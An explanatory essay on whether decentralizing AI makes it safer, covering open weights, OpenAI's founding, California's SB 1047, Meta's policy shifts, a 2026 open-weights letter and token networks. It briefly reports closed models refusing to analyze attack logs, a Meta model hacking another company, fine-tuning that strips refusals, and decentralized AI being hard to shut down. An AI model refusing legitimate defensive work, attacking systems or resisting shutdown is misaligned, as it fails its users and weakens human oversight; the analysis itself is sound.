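# Decentralization as an argument for AI safety, and what it got right

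## What can be decentralized, and which dangers are at issue

The decentralization argument in AI safety is the claim that AI is safer when no single party controls it. Since 2015, its proponents have included founders of AI laboratories, blockchain projects, engineers who train models on many people's computers, and advocates of publishing models for anyone to download. They agree more on the claim than on what to do about it. For example, a company that publishes a finished model distributes copies of it, while a network whose members vote on how to build a model distributes decisions. Whether either approach makes anyone safer depends on what it distributes and which danger it is meant to reduce.

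### How developers make and release models

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, the model processes an example, and an algorithm measures the mistake and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of building a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

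Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples chosen for a purpose, such as radiological images for a medical model. It takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can also use it to remove those refusals.

Weights are expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and the developer has to choose who gets them. Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to a service that the developer can monitor, repair or switch off, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues note that most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

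### Five things that people call decentralized

The word "decentralized" can refer to copies of the weights, the computing work, the training data, ownership and decisions, or the means of defense. A project may decentralize any one of these and leave the rest under one party's control.

A single Chinese company, DeepSeek, built the open-weight model R1 and released it in January 2025. After that, DeepSeek could not recall the copies, and anyone who had downloaded one could alter it or pass it on without asking. Each holder has complete control of their own copy, and nobody controls them all. Under joint control, by contrast, several parties must agree before anything happens. Locking a document in a safe that needs five people's keys and handing out five hundred photocopies both take it out of one person's hands, but only the safe lets the other keyholders stop one who means harm.

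Computing work can be spread across the world while one party keeps control of it. A system is distributed if it runs on machines in several places, even if they all have one owner. It is decentralized if many independent parties control it and none can decide alone. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers but remained the only party in charge. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates this case from training on machines that a community contributes. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for digital identities, draws the same distinction between location and control, using the example of the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Its machines are all over the world, but one organization, IANA, administers it. Phenomenal World (2019) pointed out that a single internet provider can likewise own most or all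 of a mesh network, in which each node passes traffic to its neighbors.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, made a similar distinction in *The meaning of decentralization* (2017). In his terms, a system is "architecturally" decentralized if it runs on many physical computers, and "politically" decentralized if many people or organizations ultimately control those computers. It is "logically" decentralized if it behaves like a swarm rather than a single object. By this account, blockchains are decentralized architecturally and politically but not logically, because they have many machines and many controllers but only one agreed record.

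The term "decentralized" is also confusing when applied to training data. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to participants such as hospitals, each participant trains it on its own records and returns only the changes, and the server combines these into the next version. Many researchers call this decentralized because the data stay with the participants. But every participant depends on the one server, and in *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) observe that the same literature also divides federated learning into "centralized" and "decentralized" types. They found no definition that holds across computing, so they propose that every claim name a component and the respect in which it is judged, such as data with respect to ownership. They also count the places a component occupies separately from the independent centers that control it, so a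 model on a thousand machines with one owner has many places but one center.

Ownership and decisions cover who picks the training data, who approves a release, who corrects the model and who may shut it down. *SoK* (2018), a survey of shared ledgers for voting, adopts Troncoso and colleagues' definition of decentralization, in which several authorities control different components and "no single authority is fully trusted by all others". The survey warns that when there are few authorities, they can collude and so recentralize the system. Counting the parties is therefore not enough, since ten companies with a common interest may act as one.

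The means of defense are the tools and habits people use to protect themselves, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or practicing responses to cyberattacks. People can spread these defenses without spreading a powerful model. For example, a developer could keep its model closed and still share the security fixes the model finds. How much defense can achieve depends on the offense–defense balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking or protecting easier for the same effort. Bengio and colleagues consider this balance still uncertain for AI.

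### Blockchains, tokens, stake and forks

Blockchains are the most developed attempt to decentralize decisions, and several AI projects build on them. A blockchain is a ledger with copies kept on many computers. Users sign transactions, the computers group these into blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain and can be detected. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that without a central office, the network needs a rule for who adds the next block. Giving each account one vote fails because a single person can open thousands of accounts.

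Bitcoin decides who adds the next block through a race to solve a puzzle that takes computing power. Other networks decide by stake, which is measured in tokens, the tradable units that the ledger records. A token network pays participants in its own token for work such as training or running AI. Stake consists of tokens that a holder commits to the network, usually by locking them up, in return for influence over its decisions and rewards. In the simplest scheme, someone with 42 percent of all the stake adds 42 percent of the blocks. In others, holders elect delegates with votes in proportion to their stake. Because influence depends on money, a takeover is expensive, but nothing in these schemes keeps holdings equal.

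A fork is a change to a network's rules. After a soft fork, computers running the old software can carry on alongside the rest. After a hard fork, the old software rejects the new blocks, and the network splits in two if some participants refuse to update. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a program on Ethereum called the Decentralized Autonomous Organization and took $50 million in Ethereum's currency. A clear majority of voting holders backed a hard fork that returned the money, so the network corrected a mistake even though it had no owner. The correction applied only to those who accepted it, and the dissenters kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic.

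Yaga and colleagues also point out that developers, the operators who publish blocks and ordinary users all have some control over a blockchain, in unequal amounts, so the common claim that no one controls it is "not strictly true". In 2013, for example, a faulty release of the most popular Bitcoin software started two competing chains. The developers chose the older version, and some users' transactions became invalid.

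### The three dangers

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system's help, such as fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Wide access might reduce misuse by letting more researchers look for flaws and by giving capable tools to defenders who could never train a model themselves. It might also increase misuse, because attackers get the same model weights, can remove the refusals, and can use the model where the developer can't monitor them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release once the weights are out.

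Loss of control means an AI system acting against human intentions when people can no longer correct or stop it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. Spreading control could help if it exposes models to outside inspection and keeps one careless developer from deciding how AI develops for everyone. But people who want to stop a system must then reach every operator who runs it. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) argue for decentralization in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* but concede that an AI organization on a blockchain would be hard to shut down.

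Concentration of power is the danger that a small group uses its control of AI to gain lasting dominance over others. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its controllers wish. If many parties hold capable models, or if no one can change a shared model alone, such a group has less power to dominate others. But whoever owns the most chips gains the most from free copies of a model, and the richest holders of a network's tokens can take control of it while it still appears to have no owner.

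The same measure can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. Publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's power over users, but it also leaves the developer unable to stop someone from misusing the model. If several parties jointly controlled a closed model, they could still stop misuse, provided they agreed to act in time.

### The single point of failure

Much of the appeal of decentralization comes from an older, well-tested idea in computing, which is to avoid single points of failure, or components whose loss stops the whole system. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), a RAND study of networks that could survive an enemy attack, compared networks that depend on a central hub with meshes in which each station connects to several neighbors. If an attack destroys the hub, no station can reach another, but messages in a mesh can take another route when a station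 is lost.

Baran simulated a grid of 324 stations, destroyed stations with varying probability, and counted the survivors that could still reach the largest surviving group. About three times the minimum number of links was enough for the network to survive very heavy attacks with little loss beyond the stations hit. But past a certain level of damage, communication collapsed quickly. (In 1964, the terminology was already awkward, because Baran called the mesh "distributed" and kept "decentralized" for a hierarchy of hubs.) Bitcoin later applied the principle to money, with a ledger that no single user controlled and that had no single point of failure.

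Decentralization protects against breakdowns as long as failures are independent. Suppose a computer breaks down on one day in ten. Of ten such computers, five or more will be down together on only about one day in 600. But if all ten run the same faulty program, they may all stop on the same day, and the extra nine add no protection. Buterin gives the example of a plane with four jet engines, which is safer than a plane with one unless the same rogue employee has put the same fault into all four. A blockchain's safety also often depends on its participants acting separately, and Buterin doubted that Bitcoin's did when the people behind 90 percent of its computing power could turn up at one conference. According to *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, distributed designs typically tolerate the failure of 30 to 50 percent of their nodes, but careless decentralization can multiply the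 openings for attack.

A million copies of an AI model's weights will survive almost any accident, but they all have the same defects and so can fail in the same way. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a repair but cannot make anyone install it.

AI also differs from Baran's problem in a more basic way. In Baran's study the threat came from outside, and everyone who depended on the network wanted it to keep running. Blockchains have the same durability. Yaga and colleagues note that one that "shuts down" may never do so fully, because a few computers may still run it. This hardly matters for an abandoned payment ledger. But an AI system may itself be the source of the harm, and the people trying to disable it may be protecting everyone else. If the system were decentralized, they would have no hub to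 disconnect, and its spare routes and copies would work against them. The engineering case for removing single points of failure does not establish whether it is good for a system to be hard to switch off when the system itself is the hazard.

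## The case for openness, from OpenAI's founding to the 2026 open-weights letter

The investors and researchers who announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015 presented wide access to AI as part of making it beneficial. The non-profit laboratory had $1 billion in pledges and two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wrote in *OpenAI Announced* that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely".

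Both wordings make distribution a goal, but only the one with "safely" limits it to what safety allows. In interviews at the time, the founders went further and described distribution as what would make AI safe.

### OpenAI's founding argument

Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", a line that Greenspun quotes from a biography of Musk in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*. More of the interview appears in *Should AI Be Open?*, a reply by Alexander (2015), a blogger who feared that openness would let the least careful developer set the pace. Musk said that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI would then be empowering a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many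 AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that if there were only one AI, far stronger than anything else, nothing could counteract it once it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

This argument holds only if four things are true. Most people with capable AI must be willing to use it against wrongdoers, and their systems must be roughly as strong as the wrongdoers'. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the second condition explicit in March 2016 when he wrote of many agents "with about the same capabilities". Defenders must also be able to stop an attack in time, which is easier with a fraud that runs for months than with an infection that spreads before anyone notices it. Finally, the systems must do what their owners want, since nobody can count on uncontrollable AIs to restrain one another.

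The founders' private emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that they feared Google's control of AI in particular. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory that worried Musk most at the time. In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and two months later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI's power. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, told Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, that a for-profit company with a huge lead might have incentives that don't match what is good for humanity.

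The founders planned to share the technology widely but leave decisions about its use and release to a few people. In June 2015 Altman wrote that "the distributed version of the future" seemed safest. In the same message he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. In November he planned a bylaw requiring OpenAI's board to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI was "not obligated to share everything", and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew closer.

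### How OpenAI became closed

OpenAI's founders wanted nobody to hold an overwhelming lead in AI, and their argument assumed that shared research would let others keep up. In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that good ideas mattered more than massive computing clusters. Then the laboratory began training AI to play the video game Dota and found that it needed far more computing than it had imagined. In a timeline published in response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. That July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and wrote that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

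OpenAI's founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever refused in September 2017, telling him that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) The founders also considered an initial coin offering, which raises money by selling a project's own digital tokens to the public. Musk rejected the idea in January 2018 because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility, and Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view. Musk resigned as co-chair the next month. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company with capped returns for investors, controlled by the non-profit.

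In its founding announcement, OpenAI spoke of spreading AI itself. Later, when it had 60 staff, it promised on a mission page to spread AGI's "benefits" as widely and evenly as possible. People can receive benefits from a system that one company controls, so the new promise did not protect against the danger that Musk and Altman had described to each other in 2015.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. His lawyer argued that the company had abandoned open sourcing after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments.

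### Open weights become a political cause

By 2023 the people arguing for openness were mostly outside OpenAI. That year Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its 1,821 signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. They conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that people abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

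Musk and Altman had relied on many AIs policing one another, while the Mozilla signatories relied on outsiders to examine models and regulators to act on what they found. The signatories' argument is easier to defend because it assumes nothing about how future AIs will behave. But it gives less support to publishing weights, since a developer can let outside researchers examine a model under supervision without releasing it to everyone. The signatories said they disagreed about how to manage and release open models.

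The first big legislative fight came in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. A later version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the opponents included the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

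In a letter with the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) objected that developers cannot answer for what strangers do with a model. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The comparison works for a model that adds as little to a crime as a word processor adds to a ransom note, but not for one that gives a criminal a skill they lacked.

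In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024), speaking for the image-model company Stability AI, argued that developers could not shut down models that people had already downloaded. Users had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. But Brooks was describing earlier drafts of the bill. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the shutdown duty applied only to models developers "themselves control", and downloaded models would contain no kill switch. Wiener also amended the bill in August to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model.

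Brooks read the bill as requiring developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after spending $10 million on modifying it. The only way to guarantee this for an open-weight model might be not to publish it. Brookings, a think tank, disputed that reading, arguing that the bill mostly spelled out the reasonable care that existing law already required.

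Both sides accepted that nobody can recall published weights. Brooks treated this as a reason not to impose duties that open developers cannot meet, but it could equally be a reason to require more care before release.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks (Newsom, 2024). Neither reason concerned open source, so advocates of open weights got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not endorse their argument. If he was right about small models, regulators might one day have to oversee more open-weight models than SB 1047 would have covered.

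### Meta's changing position

Meta was the largest company to make openness its strategy. It launched the Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argued that open models would be safer because many people could scrutinize them. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computers could keep smaller bad actors in check. Altman had instead counted on well-meaning people outnumbering the bad ones. Zuckerberg's argument may be more realistic, but it makes safety depend on power being unequal and on the right people having more of it. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), skeptics thought Meta favored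 openness because it had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free product.

Meta then became less open with its models. In July 2025, Zuckerberg warned that, given the risks of superintelligence, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026).

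Meta turned back toward openness on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and announced a plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in which he attacked the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). The essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

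Throughout these changes, Meta alone decided what to publish. Publishing weights, as Meta did with Llama, gives outsiders lasting control over the released version but no say over whether the next one will be open.

### The letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that the release rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington began discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead.

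On July 24, a week after Kimi K3 appeared, a group of American technology companies and their allies responded with an open letter that did not mention China or Moonshot. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By August 3, Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270.

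Its safety case begins with outside scrutiny. The signatories write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can test an open-weight model, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards for it. This is the Mozilla argument of 2023, and the part about detection is strong. A researcher with the weights can run any test, as often as they like, without asking the developer or telling it what they found. But to make a system safer, someone must also repair the flaws in the copies people use, and the signatories say little about how that would happen.

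The signatories' main answer to misuse is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Access through a developer's service may not be enough, because the developer can refuse. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, closed models refused to analyze the logs of an attack on Hugging Face that July, and the company had to use open ones. The argument shows that defenders benefit from open weights, but not that they benefit more than attackers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

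The signatories also apply the engineering idea of single points of failure. If a few closed models serve everyone, a breach or breakdown at one company affects all its customers, and so can a government order. In June 2026, Forlini writes, the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. Such an order could not have removed an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether the order was justified. Copies of a model also share its defects, so protection against defects would require many different models, which is closer to what the signatories mean by keeping the frontier "plural".

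The argument from competition is partly economic. When many companies can adapt and sell a capable model, prices fall, and competition spreads to cloud services, chips and applications. The signatories add that competition keeps AI's gains from going to only a few people or companies, which connects the argument to concentration of power. Open weights lower the cost of entering the market for AI services, but they lower the cost of training the next leading model much less, because a newcomer still needs the chips. The market can therefore have thousands of sellers who all depend on a few developers continuing to release their weights.

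The fifth argument, **user control**, is the best supported. An organization that runs a model on its own computers can keep its data private, adapt the model to its work and go on using it whatever the supplier does. But the developer can't intervene when a user does harm with the model.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should base protections on demonstrated harms. That policy is reasonable when the first harm is small enough to learn from, but poor when the first harm is catastrophic. The letter's only example of misuse is cyberattacks. It does not mention biological weapons or name any level of capability at which a developer should keep its weights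 private.

All five arguments concern copies of finished models. The signatories ask for cheaper computing for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions. They don't ask for anyone outside the companies to have a say in what gets trained or released.

### What the signatories stand to gain

The signatories include businesses with quite different reasons to want open weights. Nvidia sells chips, which every organization that runs its own model needs. Replit sells a programming service built on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that loose American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

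Companies that want to decentralize AI itself signed alongside Nvidia and Microsoft. They included Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange; Venice, which sells private access to AI models and has its own token; and Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which develop ways of training models on computers in many places. These companies need open weights more than Microsoft does, since a network of independent operators can't run a model whose weights one company keeps secret. The range of signatories shows broad demand for downloadable models, but not that Nvidia or Microsoft wants to give up control of anything.

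Axios concludes that how a company makes money can help predict its position: suppliers of chips and other infrastructure favor open weights, while sellers of closed models are more skeptical. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Anthropic did not, though all three sell closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI's motive may have been to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Mozilla and EleutherAI had argued for openness for years without selling chips. If the theory is stretched to account for every signature and for Anthropic's absence, it explains little.

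Financial interest also doesn't determine whether the arguments are true. Nvidia would profit from open weights even if they didn't help defenders, just as Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its free competitors even if those restrictions didn't prevent attacks. Dismissing claims because their proponents would profit would rule out both sides' arguments and leave the question unresolved. Interest does affect how much weight the signatures deserve, because the support of more than 270 companies that expect to gain from a policy doesn't amount to 270 independent judgments that the policy is safe. It may also help explain why the letter defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising. Imitating leading models at low cost helps many of the signatories' businesses but has little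 to do with safety.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The letter opens with the programmers who published their code in the 1980s, when most companies kept theirs secret. Their successors' software now runs much of the internet. The signatories conclude that AI safety may depend on the same openness, because open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Mozilla and Zuckerberg had already cited the same history.

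Reuse carries over almost completely. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model to a local language or a hospital's records and build a product on it without negotiating with its developer. Much of inspection carries over too. Researchers can run the model on millions of test questions, record the activity inside it, and check that the version they use is the one they tested. They can't be sure of that with a closed service, because its developer can change the model at any time.

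But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. Programmers write source code for people to understand, so a reviewer who finds a faulty password check can explain what is wrong with it. No single number among a model's billions of weights contains the instruction to give a dangerous answer. Reviewers mostly have to find bad behavior by provoking it, and even a very large number of them can miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. The closest thing to source code would be the training code and data, which most developers withhold. Mozilla itself acknowledged in its SB 1047 letter that defining open source for AI is "tricky".

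Another difference is that a good encryption program stays secure after its author publishes the code, because the protection lies in a key that each user keeps private. A model's refusals lie in its weights, so publishing the weights directly weakens the safeguard, however many friendly experts examine them.

The comparison with open-source software is weakest on repairs. When someone finds a security hole in an open-source web server, its maintainers fix the code and publish a new version, and administrators install it. Some are slow, but most want the repair because the hole puts their own machines at risk. A developer can also retrain a model and publish the result, and honest users who suffer from the flaw will probably switch. Misuse is different because the harm falls on someone else. A criminal who has found a model that helps him will keep the old copy, because he has no reason to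 replace it with one that refuses.

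## Token networks and who controls them

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders a copy but no say in what the developer builds next. Since 2017, several token networks have tried to give outsiders a say by letting token holders vote on how the network develops. Their founders argue that AI built this way will be accountable to more people than AI owned by one company, and therefore safer. Whether they are right depends on who holds the tokens and what the network pays for.

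### SingularityNET's marketplace

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and David Hanson, a robot designer, presented SingularityNET in 2017 as a marketplace where AI programs could sell services to customers and to one another. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) quotes Goertzel's complaint about "a few companies essentially owning AI", which in his view meant that big corporations would eventually produce human-level AI. The project's token, AGI, would serve as both payment for services and a tool of democratic governance.

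In a draft white paper quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, SingularityNET's founders predicted that a "collective intelligence" could emerge from their marketplace as AI programs traded work. In the white paper's second version, SingularityNET (2019) set the goal of making the technology "benevolent by human standards" and promised a network that would reward "beneficial players".

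Someone has to decide which players are beneficial. According to Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, the plan left most major decisions to token holders, while a foundation provided stewardship and day-to-day management. But votes that come with tokens go to whoever can buy the tokens, a problem SingularityNET's own researchers recognized. *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (2018) proposes "rule of reputation" instead, arguing that letting the largest holders appoint delegates puts a distributed system under manual control. But the network would need AI it could already trust to assign those reputations well, a circularity the paper acknowledges.

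Goertzel's overview of his research, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), presents the safety claim as a hypothesis that AGI with a democratic, decentralized basis is more likely to develop advanced ethics, and leaves its defense to other work. Investors had already put in money without waiting for that defense. According to a report that Goertzel reproduced in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, the public token sale brought the total raised to $36 million in around 60 seconds.

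According to Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, SingularityNET became a network where developers list their services in a registry on a blockchain, which also handles payment, but the AI models run on ordinary computers elsewhere. SingularityNET therefore decentralized only the directory and the payments. A customer who buys a translation there has no more influence over the translation model than a customer of a closed service. Mafrur finds the same pattern in many AI tokens, which add token payments and votes to services that otherwise look centralized.

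In 2024 SingularityNET announced a merger with the token projects Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. CUDOS, a smaller network that rents out computing, joined them. In April 2025 the alliance's token still traded under Fetch.ai's old symbol, FET, despite a planned change to ASI. ASI:Chain, a blockchain that Goertzel's team was still rolling out in 2026, also uses the ASI name.

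### What a blockchain could add to AI safety

*Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022), by Clifton and colleagues, describes what a blockchain could do for AI safety in practice. They worked at Algovera, a company that funds AI projects through a blockchain and also paid for the paper.

The main proposal is to govern AI research through decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members would vote on which projects to fund and who may use the results. A DAO's rules run as programs on a blockchain. The example is Google in 2018, when 4,000 employees petitioned against work on autonomous warfare and management gave up a military contract. Because the employees had no real votes, management could reverse the decision at any time. A DAO could make such a decision binding, but it would do the same for any decision the majority made. The voters would also be token holders, who might not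 resemble the employees who signed the petition.

Clifton and colleagues also propose recording every retraining, code change and accident on a ledger that nobody can secretly edit. Aviation became safer partly by sharing such records. This idea is more robust because it works whether one company or a thousand strangers control the model. But an operator could still hide an accident by leaving it out, since the ledger protects only what has been entered. Other uses involve data. People could sell access to their own records without handing them over, and developers could train on more representative data and get feedback from more varied groups. These measures would do more to reduce bias than to stop someone from using a capable model to cause harm.

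Token networks introduce serious new risks. A coordinated group could buy enough tokens to take over a DAO and its treasury, and one person with many anonymous accounts could make ownership look widely spread. Large groups often fail to act on shared problems even when they know the solution, as with climate change. The members may also lack diversity. In an informal survey of 422 DAO participants, 79 percent were men between 20 and 40.

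The hardest problem is secrecy. Suppose a DAO discovers a technique that could plausibly lead to AGI and has to decide whether to continue. The voters need to know about the technique to vote sensibly, but any of them could then leak it. A small committee can keep a dangerous discovery secret while it deliberates, whereas informing an open electorate spreads the discovery before the vote.

### Goertzel's seven conditions

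The most developed version of the argument is Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026). It responds to Anthropic, which wanted the world to be able to pause AI development, and to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead that development while defenses outpaced attacks. Goertzel grants that decentralization isn't automatically safe. He argues that its safety depends on seven conditions and that his own design, Hyperon, meets them best. Hyperon combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning and the evolution of programs, and would run on ASI:Chain.

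Goertzel uses "chokepoint" to refer to whether the first AGI will need enormous, expensive computing installations. If it does, governments can find and limit them. If AGI can run on scattered ordinary machines, nobody can contain it, and the only remaining choice is which form of widespread AI to have. Hyperon, his project, is meant for ordinary machines, so he concludes that a pause was never enforceable. But Hyperon would first have to make AGI possible on those machines. The leading models still come from very large clusters of chips, and while that is true, a pause remains at least technically possible. Someone who wants to keep that option could accept his reasoning and conclude that nobody should build Hyperon.

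Observability is whether people can tell what a system is doing, including whether it has rewritten its own code or whether someone has copied it. Goertzel's case is strong here, because a company can completely control a neural network without understanding it, and outsiders can't see inside the company. Hyperon would write out its chains of inference and represent many of its ideas as readable programs. But it would also contain neural networks, and someone would have to read a very large number of inferences.

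If AI improves itself gradually, being first brings commercial advantage and status, but in a sudden takeoff it could mean controlling the future. Goertzel doesn't predict which will happen. He argues that improvements are easier to follow at any speed if they come in small, legible steps.

Forkability is whether one person or group can copy the system and run it alone for their own purposes. The related question of lead-scaling is whether a growing network keeps pulling ahead of breakaway copies or a small group can catch up with few resources. Goertzel answers both by arguing that the intelligence would lie in the network, in the knowledge that participants continuously update, the programs that trade services there, and the reputations they have earned. Someone could copy the code but not the participants, and the copy would fall further behind as more people joined the original.

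He says the offense–defense balance depends on how fast the harm arrives, how widely it spreads, whether anyone can detect it coming, whether defenders can trace it, whether a remedy exists, and how quickly defenders adapt. He thinks thousands of independent observers who share repairs would protect a network much as an immune system protects a body, but he admits that no immune response can recall a released pathogen. Vitalik Buterin has likewise criticized decentralized AI that lacks a plan for defense.

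The last condition, stewardship, is that the people in charge want what is good for humanity and are competent to act on it. Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state ultimately pursues its own dominance, while a network's aims would be a blend of its participants' aims. Rich token holders could take over the voting, so ASI:Chain is supposed to weight votes by reputation and put constitutional limits on what the majority may do.

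Goertzel reasons that if powerful AI is going to spread anyway, people should want a form of it that they can inspect, that is hard to steal and that no one can redirect alone. This is a better argument than the one OpenAI's founders made in 2015, because it doesn't assume that many AIs will keep one another in check.

He rejects uncoordinated open weights for the same reason, and so disagrees with the signatories of the July 2026 letter. Anyone can copy such a model and remove its refusals, and nobody can read its reasoning, so by his criteria it does badly on both forkability and observability. He also rates a secretive corporate laboratory poorly, because outsiders can't observe it and its owners may become the danger.

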